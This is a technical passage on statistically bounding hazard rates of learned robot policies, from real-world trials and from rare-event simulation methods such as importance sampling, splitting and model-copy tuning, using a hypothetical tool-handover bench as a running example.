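On 200 simulated household tasks, policies used as released were safe in 78% to 83% of all rollouts, but they violated a safety rule in 30% to 54% of the rollouts in which they touched anything. Further training made one policy, π0, safer in rollouts with contact, but its violation rate over all rollouts rose from 16.7% to 23.8% because it touched things far more often. Inaction doesn't always distort the figures this much. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) found that, in 70 of 81 combinations of policy and task suite, every rollout that failed the task safely involved some contact. In the other 11, at most 7.2% of such rollouts involved none.

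Huang and colleagues go further and divide by the number of occasions on which a safety rule applied, such as each grasp or each release. They monitored seven policies on 90 simulated tasks. Collisions and bad contacts were the most frequent violation, but on the larger task set unstable releases were about as likely per occasion and had fewer chances to occur. Successful rollouts also had violations, but failed ones had 1.7 to 7 times as many per occasion. Spreading contamination from raw food averaged more than one violation per occasion, so the rate is an average count, which approximates a probability only when violations are rare.

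Suppose a trial at the bench finds one event B per 1,000 handovers, twice the rate assumed earlier. Over the whole shift, the arm averages 20 handovers an hour, and the assembler is within its reach 80% of the time. All handovers happen during that 80%, because the assembler must be within reach to receive a tool.

| Denominator | Rate of event B | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Handover | 0.001 | 1 ÷ 1,000 |
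| Rollout, if one rollout is a job with ten handovers | about 0.01 | 0.001 × 10 |
| Operating hour | 0.02 | 0.001 × 20 |
| Exposure hour | 0.025 | 0.02 ÷ 0.8 |
| Working year of 2,000 hours | 40 | 0.02 × 2,000 |

The rate per handover is best for comparing policies, and it still applies if the pace of work changes. At 40 handovers an hour, the hourly rate doubles to 0.04, assuming the faster pace doesn't raise the rate per handover. The hourly rate is the one to compare with a PFH. In *Learning to Assist*, the 12-step version had eight times as many collisions per session and its sessions were shorter, so its hourly collision rate was more than eight times as high.

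Some events happen when no handover has been requested. Xu and colleagues left the robot holding an object in front of a person who sat still, for five minutes at a time, and counted how often it carried out the handover anyway. When the policy executed all 16 steps of its plan without the correction, this happened an average of 2.8 times per five minutes over eight trials, or about 34 times per hour of waiting, although the trials varied widely. With 8 steps it never happened. A builder who counted only requested handovers would miss these movements, so event A needs a rate per hour of exposure that includes the waiting.

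Counting exposure hours also prevents double counting in the risk assessment. If a technician spends one hour in every 100 inside a fenced cell, and the arm sweeps through the place where the technician stands once every 50 hours on average, contact happens about once in 5,000 operating hours. An assessor who therefore rates occurrence as "rarely" and also gives exposure a low score has counted the technician's absence twice. The occurrence score should be based on the rate while the technician is present, which is 0.02 per hour.

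### Events that nobody records

Even with a good definition, the log will miss some events. If the detector catches each event with probability d, and the builder has removed false alarms, then

true rate = observed rate ÷ d

Five recorded events in 250 hours give a rate of 0.02 per hour. If the video reviewer catches four events in five, the true rate is about 0.025, and if the reviewer catches only half, it is about 0.04. Dividing a count of zero by the detection probability still gives zero, so in that case the correction applies to the upper confidence bound instead. Supporting a claim of less than one event in 100 hours takes 300 hours with no recorded events if the reviewer catches every event, and 375 hours if the reviewer catches four in five.

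When events are rare, false alarms can distort the estimated rate more than misses do. Luo and colleagues compared their automatic scoring with human judgements of 240 videos, and their percentages work out to 160 of 162 unsafe rollouts caught and 7 of 78 safe ones wrongly flagged. Most of their rollouts are unsafe, so those seven false alarms barely change the rate. At the bench, a detector with the same error rates would produce about 90 false alarms and one genuine event in 1,000 handovers, so the uncorrected rate would be about 90 times too high. Someone therefore has to watch the flagged clips, which is tedious but possible at about 90 per 50 hours of operation.

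To estimate d, the fraction of hazardous events that a reviewer detects, the builder can stage events, such as dropping a blunt dummy knife 50 times during normal work, and count how many the reviewer reports. The builder can also compare two detectors. If a video reviewer finds 12 hard contacts, a force log records 10, and 8 appear in both, the reviewer caught 8 of the log's 10, so d for the reviewer is about 0.8. The true number of contacts is then about 12/0.8 = 15, one more than the two detectors found together.

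That estimate assumes that the two detectors miss events independently, and they often won't. Most collisions in *Learning to Assist* happened when participants held out a hand near the edge of the policy's camera view, and higher than people had in the training demonstrations. A detector using the same cameras would have its worst view where the policy is most likely to hit someone. Human reviewers can miss events too. Luo and colleagues warn that brief contacts and small changes in clearance are hard to see on video, so there may have been more misses than the two they found. In *Learning to Assist*, one of the researchers labelled the failures from recordings, and the paper reports no second count for estimating d.

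## What a set of real-world trials can prove

Suppose the builder runs the arm at the bench for 20 hours of ordinary work, with a video reviewer who misses nothing. The arm completes 400 handovers and never drops a knife or offers one point first. A clean record rules out high rates of event B, but it doesn't show that the rate is zero.

### The bound after a clean run

In the Bernoulli model, the chance of n clean handovers, (1 − p)ⁿ, shrinks as p grows. The 95% upper confidence bound is the value of p at which it has shrunk to 5%:

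(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When p is small, the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.0. For 400 handovers, the exact formula gives 0.746% and the shortcut gives 0.75%. At 20 handovers an hour, that bound corresponds to one unsafe handover every 6.7 hours. Two and a half shifts without an unsafe handover therefore can't rule out a policy that offers a blade point first about once a shift.

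At the original bench, a reflection spoiled one handover in 2,000. A policy with that flaw has an 82% chance of completing 400 clean handovers, so the trial would probably miss the flaw. Beside the busy aisle, where a reflection spoiled one handover in 100, that chance falls to 1.8%.

The 95% means that if the true rate were at or above the bound, a record this clean would turn up at most one time in 20. People often read it instead as a 95% chance that the true rate is below the bound, and *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) words it that way. That reading needs an assumption about which rates were plausible before the trial. If all rates were equally plausible, the bound is almost the same, 0.744%. A builder whose last three policies all erred in 2% of handovers has reason to be less confident that the new policy's rate is below the bound.

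Changing the confidence level changes only the multiplier, which is 4.6 at 99% and 11.5 at 99.999%. Each extra nine adds 2.3. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, asks for only 70% in its equivalent calculation, according to Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use*, and the multiplier there is 1.2. At that level, the same 20 clean hours would give an upper bound of 0.06 per hour, so a bound is hard to interpret without its confidence level. Many statistics packages print a two-sided 95% interval by default, and its upper end is a 97.5% bound, with a multiplier of 3.7.

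### When the trials do contain events

The usual bound for k events in n trials is the Clopper-Pearson bound. It applies the same idea: find the p at which the chance of seeing k events or fewer is 5%. For one event, that means solving

(1 − p)ⁿ + n p (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

and each further event adds a term on the left. A spreadsheet can find the answer as the 95% point of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k.

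For events counted over hours, the Poisson version is simpler. The upper bound on the hourly rate is a multiplier divided by the number of hours. According to Analog Devices, the multiplier for k observed events is half the chi-square value with 2k + 2 degrees of freedom at the chosen confidence level. For zero events at 95% confidence, the chi-square value is 5.991, so the multiplier is 3.0.

| Events in 400 handovers (20 hours) | Observed rate per handover | 95% bound per handover | Poisson multiplier | 95% bound per hour |
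|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.75% | 3.0 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.25% | 1.18% | 4.7 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.50% | 1.57% | 6.3 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.75% | 1.93% | 7.8 | 0.39 |

A trial with one event is still useful, since one event raises the bound by only a little over half. As the number of events grows, the bound gets closer to the observed rate. With ten failures the multiplier is 17.0, so the 95% bound is still 70% higher than the observed rate, although Analog Devices treats ten failures as enough to simply divide failures by hours.

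Some assessors would not accept the lower rows of the table. Analog Devices reports the view that any systematic failure is unacceptable, so the builder should fix the cause and restart the count from zero. Every failure of a learned policy is systematic, and retraining may not remove the cause. A builder who keeps the policy unchanged and includes the events in the bound at least knows which policy the bound applies to.

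Clopper-Pearson is slightly cautious because event counts are whole numbers, so the bound can't hit 95% confidence exactly. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (Vincent, Nishimura et al., 2024) applies a tighter bound from the statistics literature to policies trained by imitation. The method adds a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of successes before solving for the bound. The result has exactly the stated confidence, and on average it underestimates the success rate by as little as any valid bound can. Setting the random number to zero every time gives Clopper-Pearson.

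The refinement is awkward for hazards because its bound depends on a random number. For 400 clean handovers, the bound is 0.57% if that number is 0.5 and exactly zero if it exceeds 0.95. One in 20 clean sets of trials would therefore "prove" that event B cannot happen. This is mathematically sound, because a procedure with 95% confidence may be wrong one time in 20, but no assessor would want such a result in a safety file. Clopper-Pearson always gives the same bound for the same data.

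Vincent and colleagues also bound the whole distribution of a continuous measurement, which would suit the peak forces in event A. A builder who chooses the force threshold after seeing the data can't use the binomial bound for that threshold, because the results may have influenced the choice. A bound on the whole distribution covers every threshold at once, but it is much looser. With 400 contacts, the textbook version adds about six percentage points to the observed share above any threshold, and their tighter version improves on that only somewhat.

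### How many trials robot papers run

Most published trials have far fewer than 400 attempts. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) surveyed 13 papers from 2023 to 2025 on learned policies tested on real robots. They typically ran 10 to 20 trials per condition, and none reported confidence intervals. Papers from 2026 look similar. *FAR* (2026) ran 20 episodes per method and task, with up to three attempts in each. *RealDexUMI* (2026) also ran 20 trials per task, and in a separate check one policy for picking up a cube succeeded in all 20 trials. *Copper-Policy* (2026) ran 50 trials per task and had a perfect score on one of three tasks. At the high end, *RL-100* (2025) reports 1,000 successes in 1,000 trials across eight tasks and concludes that its method meets deployment requirements.

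The next table shows what a perfect score excludes, on the generous assumption that every success was also safe.

| Trials | Record | 95% bound per attempt | Per hour, at 20 attempts an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RealDexUMI*, cube check | 20 of 20 | 13.9% | 2.8 |
| *Copper-Policy*, best task | 50 of 50 | 5.8% | 1.2 |
| The bench | 400 of 400 | 0.75% | 0.15 |
| *RL-100*, all tasks together | 1,000 of 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.06 |

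Even the bound in the last row is consistent with one failure about every 17 hours, or 120 in a working year. That row also pools trials from eight tasks. If the trials were spread evenly, each task had 125 of them, and the bound for a single task is 2.4%.

Arkhangelskiy's own benchmark includes a measure closer to a hazard, the share of episodes that ended in a safety stop. Four policies moved objects between bins on a real arm, and their shares were 12.2%, 4.5%, 2.9% and, for a policy called ACT, zero. ACT's zero comes from about 150 episodes, so its true rate could still be as high as 2% per episode. ACT also dropped objects outside the workspace most often, so at the bench it might be the best of the four on event A and the worst on event B.

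Larger samples are becoming more common. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey, describes a Toyota Research Institute protocol with 50 real rollouts per task, policy and condition, and 200 in simulation. The institute's team warns that many robotics papers may be measuring statistical noise. The survey itself recommends about 100 real rollouts to report a single success rate, which keeps the margin of error within ten percentage points. That is reasonable for asking whether a policy succeeds 60% or 80% of the time, but if none of the 100 rollouts is hazardous, the upper bound on the hazard rate is still 3%.

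### Why the stopping rule matters

A fixed-sample bound assumes that the builder chose the number of trials beforehand, or at least that the results did not influence it. Vincent and colleagues point out that running rollouts until enough favourable outcomes appear breaks this assumption.

Suppose the builder wants to show that the rate of unsafe handovers is below 1%, and plans a trial of 299 handovers that passes only if all of them are safe. A policy whose true rate is exactly 1% would pass 5% of the time, a risk the builder accepts. Then handover 210 is unsafe. The builder notices that one unsafe handover in 473 would also bring the Clopper-Pearson bound down to 1%, and extends the trial. After a second unsafe handover the target becomes 628, and after a third it becomes 773. Each target is valid for a trial planned at that length from the start. But extending the trial this way gives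 the 1% policy four chances to pass, and it passes about 11% of the time. With no limit on extensions, it would be certain to pass eventually.

Starting again has the same effect. If the builder calls the bad handover a fluke and resets the count, three attempts at 299 clean handovers give the 1% policy a 14% chance of passing. Retraining between attempts makes the problem harder to see, because the released version's own record looks clean. If five successive versions all have a 1% hazard rate, there is a 22% chance that at least one produces a clean run, and the builder would release that version. The safety file therefore needs to list the versions that failed as well.

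A builder who wants the option of continuing after an event can plan for it before the trials start. Splitting the 5% risk equally between two stopping points lets the trials succeed after 368 handovers with no event, or after 555 with at most one. If no event occurs, this plan takes 69 more handovers than a plan without the second stopping point, which is about three and a half hours of work.

Robotics researchers have developed this idea mainly to compare policies. In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) note that researchers can usually run only 10 to 60 trials per setting, and that adding trials after an inconclusive fixed-sample test amounts to p-hacking. Their method, STEP, alternates between the two policies and counts each one's successes. After every pair of trials, the evaluator checks the counts against precomputed regions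 to see whether one policy is clearly enough ahead to stop. Otherwise testing continues, up to a maximum set at the start. The regions spread the permitted error across the checks, so the total stays within the limit. STEP needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential methods. If the policies perform too similarly to tell apart, the result is inconclusive.

*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends sequential comparison to finer measures than success or failure, and *AnyRank* (2026) extends it to ranking several policies. Both help a builder choose between versions of the handover policy. For a single policy, *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) tightens the interval by adding simulated rollouts to a few real ones. Vincent and colleagues point to confidence sequences for estimating one policy's rate. These are bounds that stay valid at every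 trial count at once, but they are wider than a fixed-sample bound for the same number of trials. A builder who can commit to a number of handovers in advance is therefore better off with the fixed-sample bound.

### What the trials have to resemble

The formulas above also appear in Annex D of IEC 61508-7, which describes how to judge existing software, such as an operating system or a compiler, from its record of use. The 2000 edition requires at least n = −ln α / p test cases, where α is one minus the confidence, which is the 3/n rule solved for n. The test inputs must have the same distribution as the inputs in operation, the runs must be independent with respect to the cause of a failure, and there must be an adequate way to detect any failure. The number of cases must also exceed 100, and none may fail.

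Dividing the bound by the detection probability repairs imperfect detection. The other conditions are harder.

Attempts are not independent when they share the conditions that cause errors, as handovers in the same winter sun do. Each of Arkhangelskiy's episodes contains many placements with the same starting arrangement and light, so he computes intervals by resampling whole episodes. Treating each placement as a separate trial makes the intervals too narrow. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a simulated benchmark of industrial jobs, likewise counts a whole run as one observation, because each job starts from the state the previous one left.

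Statisticians express the loss as an effective sample size, the number of independent trials that would carry the same information. For n trials in groups of m, with correlation ρ within each group, the effective sample size is n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ). If the 400 handovers came from 20 one-hour sessions of 20 handovers each, a modest correlation of 0.1 would reduce the effective sample size to 138 and raise the bound from 0.75% to 2.1%. The builder has to assume a value for ρ, because it is the correlation between failures and can't be measured from trials with no failures.

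The cautious assumption is that the handovers in a session are either all safe or all unsafe. Then there are only 20 trials, and the builder can say that at most 13.9% of hours contain an unsafe handover. If the assembler stops the arm after the first one, the rate is at most 0.14 per hour, about the same as before. If nobody stops the arm, a bad hour could contain 20 unsafe handovers, and the bound rises to 2.8 per hour. A rule that the assembler must stop the arm and report therefore improves the estimate more than several hundred further handovers would.

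The same reasoning applies to objects. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* points out that a claim about unseen objects depends on the number of objects tested, not the number of rollouts. If the 400 handovers used eight tools and none caused trouble, up to 31% of the tools the builder might add later could still cause trouble.

Ladkin and Littlewood stress the need for representative inputs above all other conditions. They wrote their paper because assessors kept meeting developers who wanted to "just put in the numbers" from operating records to get a safety integrity level (SIL). In their example, a client claims SIL 3 for a real-time operating system because it has run for some 100 million hours without failure. They reject the claim because it holds only if future inputs have the same distribution as past ones, and a similar distribution is not enough. For instance, a particular combination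 of inputs may switch on a maintenance mode that customers never use, so the operating history won't contain that combination. If the new application occasionally produces it, the software will occasionally fail, even if the two distributions match everywhere else. Hidden dependencies can be just as bad. In another case, developers had assured the assessors that their software did not rely on GPS, but it stopped working properly soon after the assessors switched on a jammer.

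Taken literally, the requirement of identical distributions rules out almost any claim about a camera-driven robot, since no two days at a bench produce the same images. IEC requires only a "similar" operational profile when it allows hours from several sites to be combined, but that wording would not exclude the maintenance mode. The builder at the bench can avoid the problem, as the client with the operating system could not, by running the trials during the work the claim is about. Handovers chosen at random from a year of normal production have the right distribution, and nobody has to describe it. But 400 consecutive handovers in one week of June are a sample only of that week. Arkhangelskiy found that moving a camera or a bin to the other side of the workspace, which he says an operator might not notice, changed one policy's completion rate by 22 percentage points.

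Ladkin and Littlewood's mathematics covers functions that return to a fixed starting state after each cycle. If a policy remembers earlier attempts, a builder can meet this condition by clearing its memory between handovers, both in the trials and in use.

### A learned component with a bound per hour

*Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (Thumm, Frei and colleagues, 2026) carries such a calculation through to a PFH. The paper is about a learned predictor of human motion used to decide when a robot must stop, not the policy that moves the robot. The predictor uses two seconds of camera images to predict where 13 of a person's joints will be over the next 0.4 seconds. It draws a sphere around each predicted position, sized on held-out recordings so that the true position should fall outside only once in 10,000 cases. A checking program called SARA shield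 lets the robot make its next movement only if the robot would stay clear of all the spheres, including while braking.

A collision the check has approved can only happen if at least one joint left its sphere. Thumm and colleagues call the joint leaving its sphere F and the approved collision D, and write

PFH = checks per hour × P(F) × P(D given F)

The robot runs a check every 4 milliseconds, or 900,000 an hour. Treating events F and D separately makes the calculation feasible, because F is common enough to count in recordings, while D is so rare that only simulation can supply enough cases.

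**Prediction failures.** To estimate P(F), they ran the predictor over recordings from Human3.6M, a public collection of motion-capture data, and found 436 failures. They could not count each prediction as a separate trial, because consecutive ones share 49 of their 50 input poses and tend to fail together. Instead, they measured how strongly failures correlate over time, added up the correlations, and divided the number of predictions accordingly. A builder with a clean trial could not do this, having no failures from which to measure the correlation. They then halved the number because the data set contains each recording twice, once with the even frames and once with the odd ones. The Clopper-Pearson bound on this reduced sample is 1.3%.

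To estimate how often a failed prediction leads to a collision, the researchers then replayed the failed predictions in simulation. Each replay put the person at a random position and angle around the robot, and the robot at a random point in a recorded pick-and-place movement. In 265 billion placements, the check approved a movement that led to contact four times. The Clopper-Pearson upper bound for four events at this confidence level is about 8.1 × 10⁻¹¹ per placement.

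| Factor | Value |
|---|---|
| Checks per hour | 900,000 |
| Upper bound on P(F) | 0.013 |
| Upper bound on P(D given F) | 8.1 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Upper bound on PFH | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ |

Each of the two bounds holds with 99.9995% confidence. Because the samples are independent, both hold together with 99.999% confidence (0.999995 squared). Two 95% bounds would have given their product only 90% confidence. The result is just below 10⁻⁶, the upper limit of PL d. The 265 billion placements represent about 23 million hours of operation, because they leave out all the moments in which the prediction was right.

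Some of the choices make the figure cautious. The camera supplies 25 images a second while the check runs 250 times a second, so one bad prediction is counted about ten times in the sum. Other choices make the figure less cautious, and the assumed exposure has the largest effect. The simulated person stands anywhere within 10 metres of the robot and is in its path for 2.3 minutes an hour. If the rate rises in proportion, a person in the path for 10 minutes an hour raises the bound to 4 × 10⁻⁶, which is PL b. The bench assembler is within reach for 48 minutes an hour, though not always in the arm's path.

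The stated confidence also doesn't account for chance in which failures were recorded. It allows for chance in the simulated placements, but these all reuse the same 436 failures, on average 600 million times each. Suppose that in one prediction failure in 200, the person is nowhere near the predicted spheres. Even if the 436 failures were independent, there would be an 11% chance that they included none like this. Such failures would push the PFH above 10⁻⁶ even if just one in 58 million placements led to an approved collision. The result depends strongly on how badly the predictions miss. When Thumm and colleagues sized the spheres from a textbook formula instead of calibrating them, the contacts rose from four to 24,722 and the bound rose to about one dangerous failure in 62 hours.

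All the test recordings also come from one person, labelled S5 in the data set. By the same reasoning that counts objects instead of rollouts, the sample size is one person. The spheres missed 1.6 in 10,000 of this person's joint positions, slightly more than the intended 1. Thumm and colleagues removed movements faster than 2 metres per second, the limit assumed in the standard on safety distances, and left people entering or leaving the workspace to later work. They state the bound only "under our test distribution" and name a larger, more varied set of motions as the next step.

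They also call the result necessary but not sufficient for PL d. More data would not change this, because ISO 13849-1 requires more than a low PFH. It also requires a control architecture of a defined category, self-diagnosis that catches faults, protection against one cause disabling several parts, and measures against systematic and software errors. The predictor has a single channel with no redundant hardware, so it cannot by itself meet a fault-tolerant category such as Category 3, in which no single fault may disable the safety function. All 436 failures were wrong predictions made with working cameras and a working computer, so the 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ figure does not cover faults such as a frozen image or a stalled processor.

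## Estimating rare events in simulation

Two and a half shifts at the bench yield 400 handovers, but a simulator can run many robots at once. In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) put a simulated walking robot through about 120,000 attempts on 1,500 parallel workers. Simulation can therefore help estimate rates that are too low to measure in real trials, though some events are so rare that even a simulator can't run enough attempts. The estimate is also of the failure rate in the simulator, which may differ from the rate at the bench.

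### The cost of plain simulation

Plain simulation, or Monte Carlo, draws situations as often as they occur in use, runs the policy in each one, and divides the number of failures by the number of rollouts n. If the true rate is p, the result scatters around p with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). For a rare event, the scatter matters in proportion to p:

relative error = √((1 − p)/(np)) ≈ 1/√(np)

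The accuracy of the estimate depends on how many failures the simulation produces, which is np on average for n rollouts with failure probability p. A relative standard error of 10% requires about 100 failures, and therefore about 100/p rollouts. Getting within 10% of the true rate with 95% confidence requires about 384/p rollouts, because a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side.

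In the work of He and colleagues, a four-legged Go2 robot walks over simulated ground with bumps and hollows. Before further training, it failed in about 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ of rollouts, or one in 2,800, so observing 100 failures would take about 280,000 rollouts. The paper counts falls and hard knocks to the body or thigh as failures, but also getting stuck and running out of time. Hazardous failures alone are rarer, so measuring their rate would take more rollouts.

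At the bench, a reflection caused event B in one handover out of 2,000, so estimating its rate with a relative error of 10% takes 200,000 simulated handovers. If the event happened once in 10 million handovers, it would take a billion, each with its own simulated camera images. A builder who only wants an occurrence class that spans a factor of ten can accept a relative error of 50%, which takes four failures, or 4/p rollouts. That is 25 times fewer rollouts, but the number still grows tenfold whenever the event becomes ten times rarer.

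### Simulating dangerous conditions more often

Importance sampling spends the rollouts where failures happen. The builder draws situations from a second distribution, the proposal, in which dangerous conditions are more common than in use. Each rollout then gets a weight:

w = frequency of the situation in use ÷ its frequency in the proposal

To estimate the failure rate, the builder adds up the weights of the failed rollouts and divides by the number of all rollouts, N:

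estimate = (sum of w over the failed rollouts) ÷ N

If the proposal makes a condition a thousand times more common than it really is, a failure under that condition counts as one thousandth of a failure. Averaged over many repetitions, the estimate equals the true rate as long as the proposal gives every situation in which the policy fails some chance of being sampled.

Suppose that every reflection on the tray leads to event B and that nothing else does. The builder simulates 1,000 handovers, adding a reflection to half of them and drawing the other half from normal operating conditions. Reflections are now about 1,000 times as common as in use, so a rollout with a reflection has a weight of about 0.001. A rollout without one has a weight of 2, because such situations are half as common as in use. About 500 rollouts end in event B, so the estimated probability of B is 500 × 0.001 ÷ 1,000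 = 0.0005, or one in 2,000. The number of reflections has a standard deviation of about 16 around 500, so the relative error is about 3%. Plain simulation would need 2 million rollouts to reach the same relative error.

The saving depends on the builder knowing that reflections cause the failure. The estimate also depends on knowing how often reflections occur, because the weights are calculated from that frequency. If reflections are twice as common at the bench as the builder believes, the real failure rate is twice the estimate, however many rollouts the simulator runs.

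### Finding a good proposal

Usually nobody knows the cause in advance. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, use a decomposition that makes clear what a search for a proposal has to achieve:

(relative error)² = (1/N) × [(1 − r)/r + d/r]

Here r is the share of rollouts that fail under the proposal, and d measures how unevenly the proposal favours some failures over others. In the reflection example, r is 0.5 and d is zero, so the error is 1/√1,000, or about 3%, as before. The best possible proposal would produce only failures, in the same proportions as in use, and its error would be zero. But constructing it requires knowing the failure rate being estimated.

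The cross-entropy method approaches the event in stages. For event A, the builder might first collect simulated contacts above 20 N, shift the proposal towards the situations that produced them, and repeat at 40 N and so on, up to the trip setting of the force limit. The builder then runs weighted rollouts from the final proposal to estimate the rate.

Splitting uses a similar series of thresholds but needs no weights. At each threshold, the simulator continues with copies or small variations of the rollouts that reached it, so no stage depends on sampling a very rare event. Suppose one simulated handover in 50 exceeds 20 N, one in 40 of those exceeds 40 N, and one in 50 of those reaches the trip setting. The rate is then 1/50 × 1/40 × 1/50, or one in 100,000. Splitting returns both the rate and examples of rollouts that reach the event.

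Both methods need a graded quantity such as force. In event B the blade either points at the hand or doesn't, though the knife's angle could be used to make a graded version. The alternative is to train a predictor on rollouts labelled as failures or successes, but a good policy produces hardly any failures to learn from. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gets round this by training the predictor on earlier versions of the agent, which failed more often. This works if the final version fails in similar ways. The predictor gives each situation a risk score, and searching for the riskiest situations finds examples of failures but not their rate. To estimate the rate, the predictor can be used as a proposal distribution that samples risky situations more often, with weights to correct for the oversampling.

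### The criticality world model

He and colleagues call their predictor a criticality world model, although it predicts only the risk of failure, not future states. For the walking robot, it is a small network that takes the robot's state and a candidate bump in the ground. Each bump has a forward distance, sideways offset, radius and height, with ten possible values for each, so there are 10,000 candidates. At each step the network scores all of them, and the simulator picks the next bump in proportion to the scores, except for 1% of draws, which are uniform. If no score exceeds 0.3, all candidates are equally likely. A rollout's weight is the product of the weights of its steps.

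With about 120,000 weighted rollouts for each version, the estimated failure rate was 3.58 × 10⁻⁴ for the starting policy and 1.47 × 10⁻⁴ after six rounds of further training on risky terrain. A run-by-run comparison found 681 attempts in which the starting policy failed and the improved system succeeded, and 335 in which the reverse happened. The weighted rollouts therefore contained at least 681 failures of the starting policy, compared with about 43 expected from plain simulation in the same number of rollouts. These counts come from deliberately difficult terrain and don't translate into failure rates, but they show that training can remove some failures and introduce others. More failures don't bring a proportionate gain in accuracy, since the weights may be very uneven.

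He and colleagues used the same approach with a real robot arm that put a banana on a plate. The network learned from 99 labelled attempts, and the test used 50 weighted ones. The estimated failure rate fell from 11.15% to 3.72% (95% interval 1.31% to 6.63%). The weights were so uneven that the 50 trials had an effective sample size of 12.44. The interval is probably too narrow, because the researchers computed it by resampling the 50 trials, which cannot add banana placements that none of them contained.

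### Randomness in the policy's own actions

The proposals so far change the situation the policy faces. If the policy draws random numbers, a rare event can also come from an unlucky draw in an ordinary situation. Yang and colleagues developed Iterative Unalignment to estimate the probability of such an event for language models that answer a fixed prompt.

The method adjusts the parameters of a copy of the model until the copy produces the rare event often. It then samples outputs from the copy and weights each one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. During the adjustment, the method pushes the copy towards the event but penalizes drift from the original, and it strengthens the penalty when the effective sample size drops.

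Pushing the copy toward the event requires a signal before the event has ever appeared, so Yang and colleagues use a stand-in. If the event is a software agent obtaining elevated permissions and then issuing a destructive delete command, the stand-in can be the delete command alone. A stand-in that covers more than the event only wastes some samples. If it leaves out part of the event, the copy may rarely produce that part, and the estimate will usually be too low.

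The tests covered more than 300 events, some as rare as 10⁻⁹, on two small language models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2. For events in which particular words appear, with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain simulation, even after counting the computation used to adjust the copy. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, the 95th-percentile error for events with probabilities below 10⁻⁷ averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 16. Estimates this accurate would usually put a policy in the right occurrence class or the next one. Plain simulation would need at least 10 million samples, on average, to produce one event with a probability below 10⁻⁷.

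All these tests used text, and robots raise problems that text does not. The weights require the probability of each action under both versions of the policy. A policy that outputs actions as a sequence of tokens, as a language model outputs words, provides that probability directly. He et al. point out that there may be no practical way to compute it for policies based on diffusion or flow, two common designs that turn random noise into motion. Long tasks are also difficult because the weight multiplies one ratio per action, so small differences accumulate over hundreds of actions.

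### When the proposal misses a way of failing

The most dangerous error in importance sampling is to use a proposal distribution that covers one kind of failure but misses another. In *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020) proved that the resulting estimate can be far too low while looking precise.

Their example, which has a single normally distributed input and failures at both ends, transfers easily to the bench. Suppose the assembler's hand varies from side to side around its usual position, and the policy makes hard contact if the hand is at least 4 standard deviations to the right or at least 3.6 to the left. The true rate is about 1.9 × 10⁻⁴, mostly from the left side. A builder who has found only the failures on the right centres the proposal there. The chance that a simulated handover then lands in the failing region on the left is about one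 in 70 trillion, so it will never come up. The estimate settles at 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, which is six times too low. The computed error is small because the results vary little between rollouts, and running more rollouts shrinks it further without correcting the estimate.

Cross-entropy and splitting can have the same problem, because a search that starts from easier events tends to follow whichever failures it finds first. Arief and colleagues warn against relying on either method when nobody knows the structure of the failures.

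They propose requiring an efficiency certificate, which is a proof that the number of rollouts needed for a given relative accuracy and confidence grows only as a power of log(1/p). When p falls from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁸, plain simulation needs 10,000 times as many rollouts, while log(1/p) only doubles. A proposal distribution made up of several normal distributions can be certified if one of them is centred on the most likely failure in each separate region. In the hand example, the builder would need one at 4 and another at −3.6. For a camera-driven policy, nobody has a complete list of these most likely failures.

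Arief and colleagues offer a relaxed certificate, which requires an upper bound on the failure rate. Their method trains a classifier on simulated successes and failures, enlarges the region it marks as failing until that region contains every true failure, and then applies importance sampling to the enlarged region. This overestimates the rate rather than underestimating it. But the classifier must have a false negative rate of exactly zero, and the proof that it does relies on orthogonal monotonicity, which roughly means that pushing any input further in its dangerous direction never turns a failure into a success.

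This is plausible for the approach speed of an arm, since a faster arm hits harder. It is doubtful for images, because a policy might misread the blade under a medium reflection and recognise it under a stronger one. A learned policy can therefore easily fail to meet the condition for event B.

### A bound that allows for failures nobody found

A simpler protection is to keep part of the simulation at normal frequencies. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, three researchers at Berkeley and one at DNV, a Norwegian assurance company, draw a share α of the rollouts from the region they suspect and the rest from normal operating conditions. No weight can then exceed W = 1/(1 − α), even in a region that nobody suspected. With V for the sample variance of the weighted outcomes and β for one minus the confidence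 level, they prove this upper bound on the failure rate:

bound = estimate + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7W ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1))

A Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts an outcome together with its uncertainty, locates the suspect region. Each new test is run near the boundary between passing and failing, where a result is most informative.

The method has two published tests, neither with a learned policy. In the first, a car had to brake behind another car. A simple model classified starting conditions as safe based on braking at 8 m/s², but the test used 3 m/s², and 0.845% of the runs ended in a collision. The gap between the bound and that figure shrank roughly in proportion to 1/N, compared with 1/√N for plain simulation. In the second, a drone with a conventional controller had to stay within a band of heights. With a million rollouts at 99.9999% confidence, the method gave a bound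 of 1.38% and plain simulation gave 1.43%, against a reference rate of about 1.37%. A failure rate above 1% isn't rare by safety standards, and the difference between the two bounds is too small to matter to an assessor choosing an occurrence class.

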